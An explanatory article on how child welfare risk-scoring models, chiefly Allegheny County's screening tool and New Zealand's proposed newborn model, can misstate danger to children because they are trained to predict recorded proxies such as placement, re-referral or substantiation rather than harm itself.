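# How proxy outcome choices distort risk-scoring algorithms in child welfare

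## How a report about a child becomes a risk score

Child protection agencies in the United States run hotlines for people who suspect that someone is abusing or neglecting a child. A report to an agency is called a referral. Agencies do not have the staff to investigate every referral, so hotline workers screen some in, which sends them to an investigator, and screen out the rest, which closes them without an investigation. Since 2016, some agencies have given these workers a predictive risk model, a statistical model that uses administrative records to estimate the chance of a later recorded event.

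Agencies want to prevent serious harm to children, but much of that harm happens at home and is never recorded. Developers therefore train their models to predict events that agencies do record instead, such as another referral about the same child, an official finding of maltreatment, or a child's removal to foster care. This choice affects which children score high, and researchers disagree about how much damage it does.

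The Children's Bureau published the latest national figures, for federal fiscal year 2024, in January 2026 in its *Child Maltreatment* series, which draws on state data. Agencies received an estimated 4.365 million referrals that year and screened in 47.1% of them, down from 57.6% in 2017, according to Child Welfare Monitor's *Child Maltreatment 2024* (2026), a blog's analysis of the federal report. The agencies confirmed 532,228 children as victims, about one in six of the children whose cases they took up. These counts depend heavily on state policy. New Jersey confirmed 1.2 victims per 1,000 children and Maine 15.4, but Maine is unlikely to have more than ten times as much maltreatment. Overall reports have also risen while confirmed cases have fallen, according to Finkelhor and Saito's *Updated Trends in Child Maltreatment, 2024* (2026).

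### From the call to the court

Suppose that a teacher in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, is worried about two brothers, aged five and nine, who keep coming to school hungry and say that there is no heat at home. The family is invented. The procedure is the one that Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2024), in *Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, describe for the county, which has 1.2 million residents and includes Pittsburgh. (Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan also built the county's scoring tool.)

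The teacher can call the state hotline or the county's own. State staff then classify the referral. If it alleges severe neglect or abuse as state law defines it, it falls under Child Protective Services (CPS), and the county must begin an investigation within 24 hours. Hunger and a cold house would more likely fall under General Protective Services (GPS), the category for children who may be at risk because of inadequate parental care. For these referrals, the county can decide whether to investigate. Most referrals are GPS. In 2017, they made up 11,751 of the 15,768 referrals the county received, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019).

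A county call screener then gets what detail the teacher can give, looks the family up in the county's records, rates the risk to the boys and their present safety, and runs the scoring tool. The screener recommends whether to investigate, and a supervisor decides. In some cases, a worker first visits to check on the children, which is called a field screen. Under the rules in force when the tool was introduced, the county did this if, for example, the allegations affected a child aged three or younger, or the family had its fourth referral in two years without an investigation. Between April 2010 and May 2016, before the tool came into use, the county screened out 52% of its GPS referrals. That figure comes from Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019), a collection that includes the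 developers' 2017 report on the first version of the tool.

If the supervisor screens the brothers' referral in, an investigator from a regional office visits the home, talks to people who know the family and may gather medical information. State law allows 60 days. The investigator and a supervisor then decide whether to open a case, which can mean monitoring or services, either voluntary or required. In many investigations the official result is substantiation, an investigator's finding that maltreatment occurred. For GPS referrals, though, the developers found that substantiation had no very meaningful definition in Pennsylvania, so the brothers' case might never produce a clear finding either way.

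Placement is the removal of a child from home into foster care or other out-of-home care. A judge must order it, and the parents, children and county all have lawyers. Most investigations do not lead to placement. Under the first version of the tool, about 9% of the GPS referrals that the county investigated led to the removal of at least one child within 90 days. Nationally, 167,730 children entered foster care in fiscal year 2024, according to Child Trends (2026).

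Each step leaves an entry in a database: the referral and the people it names, the screening decision, the opening of a case, and the placement. The database records what happens in the home only if somebody reports it. State rules also require the county to expunge unfounded reports, in some cases after a year and 120 days. The brothers' referral would never reach the national statistics because, as Child Welfare Monitor notes, the federal data leave out Pennsylvania's GPS cases. Yet the state received 176,496 GPS reports in 2024, compared with 41,070 CPS reports.

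### Why the screener's decision is hard

A typical referral takes 30 to 60 minutes to process. In April 2019 the county had 23 screener positions, with as few as 4 people on duty on a weekend evening. In late 2017, when the county was short of staff and getting more calls than usual, screeners began sorting referrals into piles by how serious they sounded, before reviewing the records or running the tool. A week or two later, some referrals in the "likely not serious" pile turned out to have high scores. The county admits in its FAQ that it was lucky to catch the problem.

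The only new information a screener receives is a caller's account of a home the screener has not seen. The Associated Press (2017) reported that allegations about unsafe or unsanitary living conditions are particularly hard to gauge. The county also had a data warehouse which, according to the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette (2017), held more than 640 million records on about 1 million people. Screeners could open these records before the tool existed, but they had little guidance on how to weigh so much information. A father's recent arrest might decide one child's referral and go unnoticed in another's. Experience does little to correct this inconsistency, because screeners do not normally find out what happens to families after the screening decision.

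An unnecessary investigation disrupts a home and may stigmatize the family, while a referral that the county wrongly closes can leave a child in danger. The developers looked for children who died or nearly died of maltreatment more than 50 days after an earlier referral, and found 21 whose referrals dated from April 2010 to February 2015. The county had screened out 10 of them.

Less drastic outcomes are far more common and harder to interpret. Of the children whose GPS referrals the county screened out between March 2010 and April 2014, 53% had another referral within two years and 5% entered placement. For children whose referrals it screened in, the figures were 45% and 13%. Neither a second referral nor a placement after an investigation proves whether the first decision was right.

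### What the tool adds

The Allegheny Family Screening Tool automates the work of reading and weighing the records. In 2014, the county chose a team led by Rhema Vaithianathan of Auckland University of Technology to develop it. Version 1 ran from August 2016 to November 2018 and predicted both placement and re-referral, meaning a later referral about the same child. Version 2 replaced it in December 2018 and, among other changes, predicts only placement.

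Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues (2019) describe in *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* how they built Version 2. They started with 45,801 past records, each covering one child in one screened-in referral, and noted whether the child entered placement within two years. They attached 451 variables to each record, covering the child, the family, the alleged perpetrator and the referral. These came from child welfare, jail, juvenile probation, behavioral health and birth records, and included the allegation, which Version 1 had left out. They then used LASSO, a form of regression that drops variables that add little to the prediction. It kept 126 and gave each a weight. They used about 70% of the records to fit the model and the rest to test it.

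When the screener runs the tool on the two brothers, the software collects the same variables for each boy and uses the weights to combine them into a probability of placement within two years. It then converts the probability into a score from 1 to 20, with about 5% of child-referrals (one child in one referral) at each score. A child who scores 20 is in the roughly 5% with the highest predicted probability. Because the score is only a rank, a 20 does not mean that placement is certain, and a child with a 10 is not necessarily half as likely to enter foster care as a child with a 20.

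The screener sees one score for the whole referral, which is the highest score any child in it received. If the five-year-old gets 16 and his brother gets 12, the referral's score is 16. This rule raises family scores because each additional child is another chance of a high score. About 15% of child-referrals score above 17, but 24% of all referrals have a score above 17 and include a child aged 16 or younger. Those referrals are investigated by default unless a supervisor overrides it.

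The score does not inform every decision. The software also scores CPS referrals, but the law already requires the county to investigate those. In April 2017, about 10% of incoming referrals got no score because the county had no more than basic demographic data on anyone involved. The county shows the score only to screeners and their supervisors. The investigator who visits the brothers and the judge do not know it, so a high score cannot directly affect the later decision to remove a child, which is the outcome the model predicts.

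### Measuring accuracy, and accuracy at what

Developers usually summarize a model's accuracy with its AUC, short for "area under the curve." For a model that predicts placement within two years, the AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen child who entered placement in that time has a higher score than a randomly chosen child who did not. If two children who entered placement scored 18 and 9, and three who stayed at home scored 14, 6 and 3, there are six ways to pair a child from the first group with one from the second. The child who entered placement has the higher score in five of those pairs, so the AUC is 83%. Random scores would average 50%.

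Version 2 has an AUC of 76%. The developers first reported a similar AUC for Version 1's placement model, but the county later lowered the figure to 70% because siblings had ended up in both the fitting and testing data. The developers had therefore tested the model on some of the same families they used to fit it. For Version 2, they kept all the children in a referral in the same dataset.

An AUC describes the whole ranking, but a screener has to make a yes-or-no decision, so the errors at a particular cutoff matter more. A false positive is a case that the model flags as high-risk but never leads to the predicted event, such as a boy who scores 19 and is still living at home two years later. A false negative is a case that the model doesn't flag but does lead to the event, such as a girl who scores 7 and enters foster care the following spring.

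Slides from APHSA's *Prediction Learning Prevention in Child Welfare Part 2* (2020), a webinar for human services agencies, give the rates for Version 2 on its test data. With about a quarter of referrals flagged, 47.6% of the flagged referrals led to a removal, and these accounted for 53.7% of all removals. Per 1,000 referrals, that is roughly 250 flags, of which 119 are correct and 131 are false positives. The model misses another 103 or so removals. Lowering the cutoff would catch some of them but would also flag more families whose children stay at home.

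All of these figures measure how well the score predicts placement. Placement is the model's label, the recorded event that developers train it to predict. The outcome of concern, which the agency wants to prevent, is serious harm to a child. Nobody can observe that harm directly across thousands of families, so placement is used as a proxy, a label that stands in for it. Suppose the five-year-old scores 19 and stays at home, where an adult injures him and nobody finds out. He counts as a false positive in the accuracy figures. If a court had instead removed him from a home where he was in no danger, he would have counted as a correct prediction.

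The county does not always distinguish harm from the proxy used to train the tool. On its current web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services describes a score that "estimates the likelihood of a child experiencing harm within two years," but the developers trained Version 2 to predict placement. Vaithianathan and colleagues are more careful, writing that true maltreatment rates are very difficult, if not impossible, to determine. They accept as valid the concern that a model like theirs may predict how the child protection system will respond to a family rather than the danger to the child.

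## Why predicting a recorded event can misstate the risk of harm

A short formula shows how a model can be right about placement and wrong about danger. Let H stand for harm: H = 1 for a child who suffers serious harm in the two years after a referral, and H = 0 for a child who does not. Let Y stand for the label: Y = 1 if the child enters placement in those two years, and Y = 0 otherwise. The agency wants to know P(H=1), the probability of harm. The model estimates P(Y=1), because the database contains Y and does not contain H. The formula connecting them is:

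P(Y=1) = P(Y=1 given H=1) × P(H=1) + P(Y=1 given H=0) × P(H=0)

P(Y=1 given H=1) is the chance that a child who suffers harm enters placement. It falls short of 1 because somebody has to notice the harm and report it, the county has to investigate, and a judge has to agree that the child should leave home. P(Y=1 given H=0) is the chance that a child enters placement without suffering serious harm. P(H=1) and P(H=0) are the probabilities that a child does and does not suffer harm, and they add up to 1. The placement records give only the total, with nothing to separate the harmed children from the others. (For the moment, suppose that the agency's own decisions have no effect on whether harm occurs. That is false, and a later part of this section drops it.)

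Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error*, apply the same formula to a child with a given set of records. They write α for the chance that an unharmed child gets the label, and β for the chance that a harmed child does not. The formula becomes P(Y=1) = α + (1 − α − β) × P(H=1). Because these errors are in the label, even a model that predicted every placement perfectly would reproduce them.

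If the error rates α and β are the same for every child and add up to less than 1, the errors do not change how children rank by risk. The predicted probabilities misstate the probability of harm, but they still rise with it, so the child in most danger still gets the highest score. Such errors would matter little for Allegheny's 1-to-20 score, which is only a rank. *Understanding the mechanism of racial bias in predictive risk models* (Dinh, 2021) makes a similar distinction. Random errors in the label tend to cancel out across many children, but a model learns any error that its inputs can predict, and the ranking becomes less accurate if that error is larger for some children than for others. When α or β differs between groups of children, the result is label bias.

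### A worked example

Suppose that two groups of children, A and B, face exactly the same danger, and that 10% of each group will suffer serious harm. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) In group A, half of the harmed children enter placement, and so do 2% of the unharmed ones. In group B the figures are 70% and 6%, perhaps because teachers and doctors watch its families more closely, or because investigators are quicker to doubt its parents. The placement rates are then:

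- Group A: 0.50 × 0.10 + 0.02 × 0.90 = 0.068, or 6.8%
- Group B: 0.70 × 0.10 + 0.06 × 0.90 = 0.124, or 12.4%

A model that accurately predicts placement would rate the average child in group B as 1.8 times as risky as the average child in group A. Group A would need a harm rate of about 22% to match group B's placement rate.

Per 1,000 children, group B has 56 more placements than group A, and 36 of these extra placements involve children who suffer no harm. The placement rate for unharmed children differs by only 4 percentage points between the groups (2% and 6%), compared with 20 points for harmed children (50% and 70%), but there are nine times as many unharmed children. When harm is rare, even a low rate of mistaken labels can have a large effect.

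Now suppose the developers choose re-referral as the label. In group A, 60% of harmed children and 20% of unharmed children are referred again. In group B, the figures are 80% and 45%. Overall, 24% of children in group A and 48.5% in group B are referred again, so a model that predicts re-referral accurately would rate group B as about twice as risky.

| Per 1,000 children (invented) | Group A | Group B |
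|---|---|---|
| Suffer serious harm | 100 | 100 |
| Enter placement | 68 | 124 |
| Share of these who suffer harm | 74% | 56% |
| Have a re-referral | 240 | 485 |
| Share of these who suffer harm | 25% | 16% |

The re-referral label also carries less information about harm within each group. If some children in group A had a 30% risk of harm instead of 10%, their chance of placement would be 16.4%, compared with 6.8% for the rest of the group, but their chance of re-referral would be only 32%, compared with 24%. A model trained to predict re-referral would therefore be far worse at distinguishing these children from the rest than one trained to predict placement.

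This example does not prove that placement is the better label in a real county. Other invented numbers could reverse the comparison, for instance if callers treated the two groups alike and judges did not. The real values of α and β are unknown because nobody knows which children suffered harm.

### Why checks against the label miss the error

The records that developers hold back to test a model contain the same label as the training records, with the same errors. Suppose that children in groups A and B face equal danger, but the model gives every child in group A a 6.8% chance of placement and every child in group B a 12.4% chance. The developers then check the model's calibration by comparing the predicted chances with how often placement occurred. They find that 6.8% of group A and 12.4% of group B entered placement, so the model passes the check both overall and within each group, even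 though it rates children in equal danger differently.

A higher AUC would not be enough to show that the model predicts harm either, because tests on held-back records assess only how well it predicts the recorded event. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023), a companion paper by the same Carnegie Mellon team, separates two steps that developers often treat as one: choosing a recorded event to represent what the agency cares about (measurement) and predicting that event.

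They recommend the Oracle Test, a thought experiment that Alexandra Chouldechova and colleagues had proposed and applied to child welfare tools. It involves imagining a model that predicts the label with perfect accuracy and asking what concerns remain. In the invented example, a perfect placement model would flag 68 of every 1,000 children in group A, including 18 who would suffer no harm, and miss 50 who would. In group B, it would flag 124 of every 1,000, including 54 who would suffer no harm, and miss 30 who would. Its AUC would be 100%, but an unharmed child in group B would be three times as likely to be flagged as an unharmed child in group A, and more data or computing power would not change that.

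*Ground(less) Truth* also recommends testing a model on recorded events that it was not built to predict. The test's independence depends on who records those events. A placement model may predict later referrals well because the same neighbors, teachers and investigators produced both records. The Allegheny tool's developers compared its scores with hospital injuries because a different set of people records those injuries.

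### Why leaving out race does not cure it

If groups A and B were racial groups, withholding race from the model might not remove the gap in predictions, because the model can partly reconstruct it from other inputs. Suppose that the groups are the same size, that 80% of group B and 20% of group A have an earlier referral on file, and that within each group the earlier referral is unrelated to either harm or placement. A model that uses only this variable would predict an 11.3% chance of placement for children with an earlier referral and 7.9% for the others. Its average prediction would be 10.6% for group B and 8.6% for group A. The gap is smaller than before, but the two groups are still in equal danger. Each further input that differs between the groups could move the predictions closer to the original 12.4% and 6.8%.

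The developers of Version 1 of the Allegheny tool tested their placement model with and without race as an input. The AUC was 77% with race and 76% without it, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services collection, though both figures predate the correction for siblings. Race therefore added almost nothing to the model's accuracy, perhaps because the other variables already contained most of the same information, or because race carried little information about placement. The two AUCs are not enough to tell which. They measure how accurately the model predicts placement, not whether placement means the same thing for Black and white children.

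Dinh's dissertation examined that question in a different kind of model, which scores children at birth in an unnamed US jurisdiction so that agencies can offer voluntary services. One of the dissertation's two supervisors was Vaithianathan, the Allegheny tool's lead developer. The model predicts placement by age three from 459 variables, none of which is race. Dinh used data on 48,034 Black and white children born between 2012 and 2015. Among those who scored 20, the top score, 25% of white children and 16% of Black children entered placement by age three.

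Dinh then compared the risk of placement with the risk of death from an accident, violence or maltreatment, as a stand-in for severe abuse and neglect. The two risks rose together among both Black and white children, but the link was stronger for white children. At the same high risk of placement, Black children had a lower estimated risk of such a death than white children. At the same low risk of placement, they had a higher one. Dinh concludes that placement is a better proxy for maltreatment among white children than among Black children. These estimates depend on few deaths, since only about 6 in 1,000 children in this population died of any cause. Some of the deaths counted were also accidents that may have involved no maltreatment.

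A more radical remedy would be to ask what score a child would have received if they were of another race. *Fairness in Risk Assessment Instruments* (2020) explains why developers do not use this standard. It would usually rule out most of the inputs to a risk model, including a family's history, because race may have affected them. It could also lead to a worse decision. If discrimination has put a child in greater danger, a screener should not ignore that danger because a child of another race would have been safer.

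### Children whose outcomes are missing

Developers often know the label only for children whom earlier workers treated in a certain way, a problem called selective labels. The example so far has assumed that they know it for every child. To build Version 2, Vaithianathan and colleagues started with 82,211 records covering referrals received between April 2010 and July 2014. They left out the 36,410 (44%) that the county had screened out and used the 45,801 that it had screened in. But the finished tool scores both kinds of referral, because it is used before the county decides whether to investigate.

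The developers left out referrals that the county had closed without an investigation because those children had much less opportunity to enter placement, which normally follows an investigation. Some were still placed, usually because a later referral led to an investigation. If the developers had counted all the others as safe, the model would have learned to give low scores to the kinds of families that screeners used to screen out, regardless of what was happening in those homes.

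Fitting the model only to screened-in records creates a different problem, because past screeners acted partly on information that never reached the database, such as how frightened a caller sounded. Two families might have identical records. A caller describes bruises on a child in the first family, and the screener sends an investigator. The call about the second family is vague, and the screener closes it. Developers then fit the model to data that include only the first family. When a vague call comes in about a third family with the same records, the model will base its score on what happened to the first family, and will probably score the third too high. Scores could also be too low if past screeners tended to close a type of referral that was in fact dangerous.

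Researchers can reweight the screened-in records to resemble all referrals, but only in characteristics that the database contains, which do not include details such as the caller's tone of voice. More data of the same kind would not help either, because the county would still investigate some families and close the referrals of others.

### When an investigation changes the outcome

The developers of Version 1 said they would ideally have used a set of referrals that nobody acted on, with the children followed for two years to see which of them came to harm. No agency could collect such data. In the real records, what happened after a referral depended partly on what the county did. They therefore fitted their re-referral model to screened-out children and their placement model to screened-in children, so that each model's predictions applied to a single screening decision.

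A screener needs to compare what would happen to a family if the county closed the referral with what would happen if it investigated. Statisticians call these potential outcomes, and only one of them happens to each family. A model trained on all past referrals, without regard to what the county did, estimates a mixture of the two.

Suppose that investigators can usually get the heat back on in cold homes like that of the two brothers in the earlier example, and that a visit reduces the share of such families with another referral within six months from 40% to 10%. If screeners have always sent an investigator, the recorded rate is 10%, and an ordinary model gives these families a low score. A screener who relied on that score would close the referrals that investigations help most.

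Coston, Mishler and colleagues (2019) tested for this problem in *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness*, using data on more than 30,000 calls to the Allegheny hotline. (Chouldechova, a coauthor, had earlier written a paper about the county's tool with its developers, but this study used new models built for research.) The researchers predicted re-referral within six months, because placement could not show what would have happened without an investigation. They fitted one model to all the calls, as is standard practice. They fitted a second, which they call a counterfactual model, only to the screened-out calls, to estimate the chance of re-referral if the county did not investigate.

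When the team compared both models with what had actually happened, the standard model looked better. But that comparison counts it as a mistake if a model gives a family a high risk and an investigation then averts the re-referral. Coston and colleagues therefore used a method called doubly robust estimation, which works as follows:

1. Predict, for every call, the chance of re-referral if the county had screened it out.
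2. For the calls that it did screen out, compare the prediction with what happened.
3. Use those errors to correct the overall estimate, giving extra weight to screened-out calls that resemble the ones the county usually screened in.

The result is right on average if the model correctly estimates either re-referral or each call's chance of being screened in. By this measure, the counterfactual model was better, and the standard model understated the risk if a call was not investigated.

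The team also built an artificial dataset of 100,000 cases, in which they knew each case's outcome both with and without intervention. Without intervention, 40% of cases would have ended badly. Only 17% did, because 55% received an intervention that cut the risk by 90%. The standard check again favored the standard model, and this time the team could confirm that the choice was wrong.

Coston and colleagues also used the hotline data to test how well both re-referral models ranked investigated families by their chance of placement, which neither model had been built to predict. The standard model had an AUC of 0.48, slightly worse than chance, while the counterfactual model reached 0.62. If each model had screened in half of the calls, the standard model would have screened out nearly half of the cases that ended in placement, and the counterfactual model 27%. An AUC of 0.62 is still weak,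 and placement is itself a proxy. But the result shows how badly a model can rank the families that worried caseworkers most when it treats a successful intervention as evidence of low risk.

Checks for racial fairness go wrong in the same way. The counterfactual model was about equally well calibrated for Black and white families when the team compared its predictions with estimates of what would have happened without an investigation. Against the recorded outcomes it looked unfair, because the county had investigated Black families more often and some of those investigations had averted a re-referral. Coston and colleagues also proved that equalizing a model's results between groups on recorded outcomes generally does not equalize them on the outcomes that would have followed without intervention.

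Their method assumes that the data include everything that influenced both the screening decision and the later outcome, which nobody can test. The team considered this reasonable because the records cover most of what screeners use. If screeners also heard something in the call that they did not write down, the estimates could be wrong. The method also does not correct errors in the label, because a counterfactual model of re-referral still predicts what callers will report.

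The two problems interact, because an investigation can change both the danger to a child and the chance that somebody records it. An investigator may make a home safer but also see things there that lead to a removal, so harm would fall while placements rose. Guerdan and colleagues therefore let α and β differ depending on whether an agency intervenes. In data from a health program that used medical costs as a proxy for need, they found that the proxy's false positive rate was 64% among enrolled patients and 37% among the others. In most of their simulations, a model that corrected for both problems using known error rates did clearly better than one that corrected for only one.

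### High risk and high benefit

Even a perfect estimate of a family's risk of serious harm if the county does not investigate would not show how much an investigation would reduce that risk. In an invented example, one family's risk is 40% without an investigation and 38% with one, while a second family's risk is 20% without an investigation and 8% with one. A risk score ranks the first family higher, but investigating 100 families like the first would prevent 2 cases of harm, and investigating 100 like the second would prevent 12.

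The difference matters because agencies cannot investigate everyone, and because an investigation can harm a family as well as bring it better services. For some families, an investigation could do more harm than good, even when the risk is high.

Agencies still have reasons to rank by risk. Coston and colleagues point out that child welfare agencies must respond whenever they have significant suspicion that a child is in danger, so they usually look for the riskiest cases. An agency that ranked purely by benefit would sometimes have to pass over a child in greater danger because it did not expect to be able to help. Benefit is also harder to estimate than risk, because it requires both potential outcomes for each kind of family instead of one. And if past investigations did little for the highest-risk families, the answer might be to offer those families something better, since the benefit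 of an investigation depends on what the agency can offer.

### How past contact raises the next score

A family's history with the agency is both a result of earlier decisions and an input to the next score. For Version 1 of the Allegheny tool, the developers built candidate variables from events in the previous 90, 180, 365 and 548 days, including earlier referrals. Version 2 also uses child welfare records. Suppose the brothers' teacher calls in October and the county closes the referral. If a neighbor then calls in March, the October referral is part of the family's history and may raise the score. A higher score makes an investigation more likely, and the investigation adds another entry to the database. By a third call, the family looks riskier still, even if nothing in the home has changed.

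This loop can occur without any false reports. A family that lives among people who readily call the hotline will build up a longer record than an equally dangerous family that nobody watches. Earlier referrals still help predict placement. In the Version 1 data, when a child or adult named in a referral had at least two other referrals in the previous year, 15% of the children entered placement within two years, compared with an average of 9%. Some of that difference probably reflects real danger, and some may reflect attention from callers and the agency, but the placement rates alone cannot show how much is due to each.

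Refitting a model can create a further loop. If high scores lead to more investigations, and those investigations lead to additional removals, the new data will seem to confirm the old scores. The tool's scores could not have influenced the placement data used to build Version 2, because those data end on July 31, 2016, and Version 1 went into use that August. Screeners' decisions could have influenced the data in a similar way, because screeners had been able to look up a family's history for years. Any later model trained on referrals received since August 2016 will also learn from the effects of the tool.

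Some of the county's rules weaken these loops. Investigators and judges do not see the score, and expunging unfounded reports removes part of the history. The formal work described above does not estimate the strength of the remaining effect. *Ground(less) Truth* deals with single decisions, and Guerdan and colleagues note that feedback matters when decisions are made in sequence.

### A simulation of New York's foster care system

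*A Data-Driven Simulation of the New York State Foster Care System* (Du, Ionescu and colleagues, 2022) examines how a whole foster care system would change if an algorithm took over screening. It tests whether a tool like Allegheny's would narrow racial gaps and reduce the number of children in care, a goal of the 2018 federal Family First Prevention Services Act.

The researchers began with federal records on Black and white children in foster care in New York from 2000 to 2017. They divided stays into short and long. Among children who entered at age 10, the median short stay was 10 days for white children and 9 for Black children, while the median long stay was 680 days for white children and 804 for Black children. The researchers used these patterns to simulate the number of children in care each month. The simulated counts for 2018 closely followed the real ones, with a correlation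 of 0.98 for each group.

The records cover only children who entered care, so the team had to assume everything about the earlier stages. They assumed that human screeners screened in 70% of the reported children who would have long stays if they entered care, and that investigators substantiated 70% of those cases. For children who would have short stays, both figures were 10%. To represent biased reporting, they also tried screen-in rates of 8% and 6% for Black children in this group, which implied that callers had reported more of them. They gave each child two random numbers in place of a case history, and varied how much these numbers overlapped between long-stay and short-stay children.

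The team trained the algorithm on these simulated histories, using children who entered care as positive examples and reported children who did not as negative ones. The algorithm then made all the screening decisions for a year, while people still made the later decisions. The team did not retrain it on the results, so the simulation covers only one round of training and leaves out the feedback loop that retraining would create.

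The number of children in care rose in every version that Du and colleagues tried, and it rose most when the two types of profile were easy to tell apart. In that case the algorithm became very good at finding children who would have long stays, so more of them entered care, and the racial gap among them widened. When the profiles were harder to tell apart, more children entered for short stays and the racial gap in short stays grew. More biased reporting also led to more short stays and a wider gap.

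Part of this result comes from the simulation's assumptions. Under human screening, 70% of the long-stay children got an investigation and 70% of those cases were substantiated, so 49% of the reported children entered care. If an algorithm screens in all of them and the substantiation rate stays at 70%, then 70% enter care. In practice, the children whom human screeners had been turning away might have weaker cases, and investigators might substantiate fewer of them. Du and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that agencies use today's tools to advise screeners, not to replace them. They offer the simulation as a starting point for debate. It shows that a model can increase the number of children in care by becoming more accurate at finding those whom the existing system would place, though it does not forecast what would happen in New York.

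## What developers chose to predict, and their reasons

Several years before Allegheny County began using its tool, New Zealand's government considered scoring newborns. A 2012 white paper proposed a risk model that would use families' official records, so that local teams could offer help before a child came to harm. Rhema Vaithianathan, later the lead developer of the Allegheny tool, had done the preliminary research with a team at the University of Auckland. The model was trained to predict substantiated maltreatment.

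A government study, *The feasibility of using predictive risk modelling to identify new-born children* (2014), tested a version that would cover about 94% of newborns. It used birth, welfare-benefit, child protection and criminal-sentencing records to predict substantiation by age two, and its AUC was 89%. The researchers then examined a hypothetical referral of the 3,114 children born in 2007 whose scores were in the top 5%. By age five, 31% of them had a substantiated finding. The group contained about a third of all the children with findings by that age.

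The researchers wrote that they could not assess the model's true accuracy, because much abuse and neglect goes undetected. They also doubted substantiation itself, because some studies suggested that referrals were a better guide to harm than investigators' findings, and because changes in New Zealand's procedures had greatly increased findings of emotional abuse. They therefore refitted the model with four other labels and used each version to pick the 3,000 children at highest risk among those born in 2007.

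| Label | Children with this event by age two | AUC | Top 3,000 with this event by age five | Top 3,000 with any substantiation by age five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any substantiation | 2.8% | 89% | 30.7% | 30.7% |
| Referral | 8.0% | 86% | 50.4% | 31.7% |
| Investigation or family assessment | 5.5% | 87% | 48.1% | 30.7% |
| Substantiation, except emotional abuse | 1.1% | 90% | 15.9% | 30.9% |
| Substantiated physical abuse, or hospital stay for a suspicious injury | 0.1% | 79% | 3.9% | 28.7% |

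In the last column, about three in ten of the children at the top of the list went on to have a substantiated finding, whichever label the researchers used. The five models used much the same family histories, which may explain why they performed similarly. This suggests that the choice among an agency's own records can matter less than it seems. But the models may have picked different children, and the column measures only substantiation, so it doesn't show whether any of the labels tracks harm.

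The label in the bottom row was the closest to physical injury, but the researchers judged it "not feasible." They had to combine three years of births to get enough cases, and only about 1 child in 1,000 had the event.

### A finding that depends on the office

Keddell (2016), in *Substantiation Decision-Making and Risk Prediction in Child Protection Systems*, argued that substantiation was a poor label because it varies for reasons unrelated to the child. In 2014, substantiated findings amounted to 26% of the referrals that needed further action in Canterbury and 50% in the Midlands region, almost the same rates as in 2010. Individual offices varied more, from 16.2% in Timaru to 54.1% in Taumarunui.

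The government's model reflected this pattern. Of the 13 variables it kept, the child protection office was the fourth most predictive. Keddell reasoned that if the offices differed only because some served needier families, this variable should have dropped out once the model accounted for other signs of need. This reasoning is suggestive but not conclusive, since a dozen administrative variables cannot capture every difference between two towns. Still, a model that raises a child's score because of the local office may be predicting how that office makes decisions.

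Standards also shift over time. Between the nine months to March 2014 and the nine months to March 2015, findings of emotional abuse fell from 7,992 to 6,326, and findings of neglect fell from 3,510 to 2,695. Referrals from outside the agency and findings of other kinds of abuse stayed stable. Keddell took this as a sign that investigators were applying different criteria to the most ambiguous cases. A model fitted to the earlier year would have learned a standard the agency no longer used.

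Keddell relied on research from other countries for evidence of differences between workers and between groups of families. In one study, social workers who generally favored removing children were more likely to substantiate the same written case. In an Israeli experiment, Enosh and Bayer-Topilsky gave workers invented cases that differed in risk, income and ethnicity. When the risk was ambiguous, the workers recommended removal in 20.4% of cases involving poor families and 3.3% of those involving better-off families. The experiment measured recommendations for placement rather than substantiation, so it also counts against using placement as the label, as Allegheny County later did.

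Keddell preferred to use the data to decide which neighborhoods needed more services, a use in which a mistake about one family would matter less. By 2016 the government had set aside scoring children at birth because it lacked "sufficient certainty" that the benefits outweighed the risks, but it was still testing other uses.

### Allegheny's first version

The developers of the Allegheny tool could not easily have copied New Zealand's label, because substantiation meant little for most of the county's referrals. They had also found only 21 children who died or nearly died after an earlier referral, too few to model. In their 2017 report (Allegheny County Department of Human Services collection), they instead started from the screener's decision and asked what would make it a good one.

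If the county closes a referral and nobody calls again, the developers reasoned, the family was probably spared an investigation it did not need. If the county investigates and the child later enters placement, there was probably serious cause for concern. Each idea gave them a label. Version 1 combined the two as follows:

1. One model estimated each child's chance of placement within two years if the county screened the referral in. It used 71 variables.
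2. Another estimated each child's chance of re-referral within two years if the county screened the referral out. It used 59 variables.
3. The software turned each estimate into a score from 1 to 20.
4. The screener saw only the highest score that any child on the referral received from either model.

Vaithianathan and colleagues give an example with two children. The older scores 12 for placement and 15 for re-referral, and the younger scores 7 and 11. The screener sees the highest of these scores, 15.

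That 15 came from the re-referral model, but the tool showed whichever rank was higher, so a 15 from the placement model would have looked the same. A family unusually likely to prompt another call could get the same score as one unusually likely to lose a child, even though placement is much rarer and far more serious than re-referral.

The developers knew that both labels were ambiguous. They noted that a family with no further agency contact may not be safe. They also pointed out that placements should be less common among screened-in children if investigations prevent harm, but that a high placement rate among those children is a sign of good screening if many placements are inevitable. The label can't be used to tell these two explanations apart.

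The developers also chose to predict events up to two years away. Screeners already focused on the crisis described in the call, and the developers wanted the score to add a longer-term view, as hospital models do when they estimate a patient's risk of readmission.

### Dropping re-referral

The developers dropped the re-referral model when Version 2 replaced the first tool in December 2018. Vaithianathan and colleagues explain the decision in a single paragraph, without figures. They write that re-referral was less closely linked to serious abuse and neglect. A high score could mean that a child was involved in a custody dispute, or that several people kept calling about the same problem. Black children were more overrepresented in referrals than at any later stage, so a model that predicted referrals tended to give them too much weight. Screeners were less likely to consider the high-scoring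 calls suitable for investigation. When the developers compared scores with hospital records of injuries, the re-referral model added nothing to the placement model.

The custody example clearly shows the label error described earlier, in which a recorded event occurs without any harm. The racial argument is a weaker reason to predict placement. Most children are placed only after somebody refers them, so callers' bias remains in the placement data. Investigators and judges may correct some of it or add to it.

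The screeners' reaction is also hard to interpret. The developers acknowledge that leaving the allegation out of Version 1 may have made its scores less convincing to staff. In Version 2 they added the allegation and dropped re-referral at the same time, so either change could explain any improvement in how staff saw the scores.

The re-referral model had provided a useful, if crude, estimate of what would happen if the county closed a referral. Version 2 dropped that model and has no equivalent.

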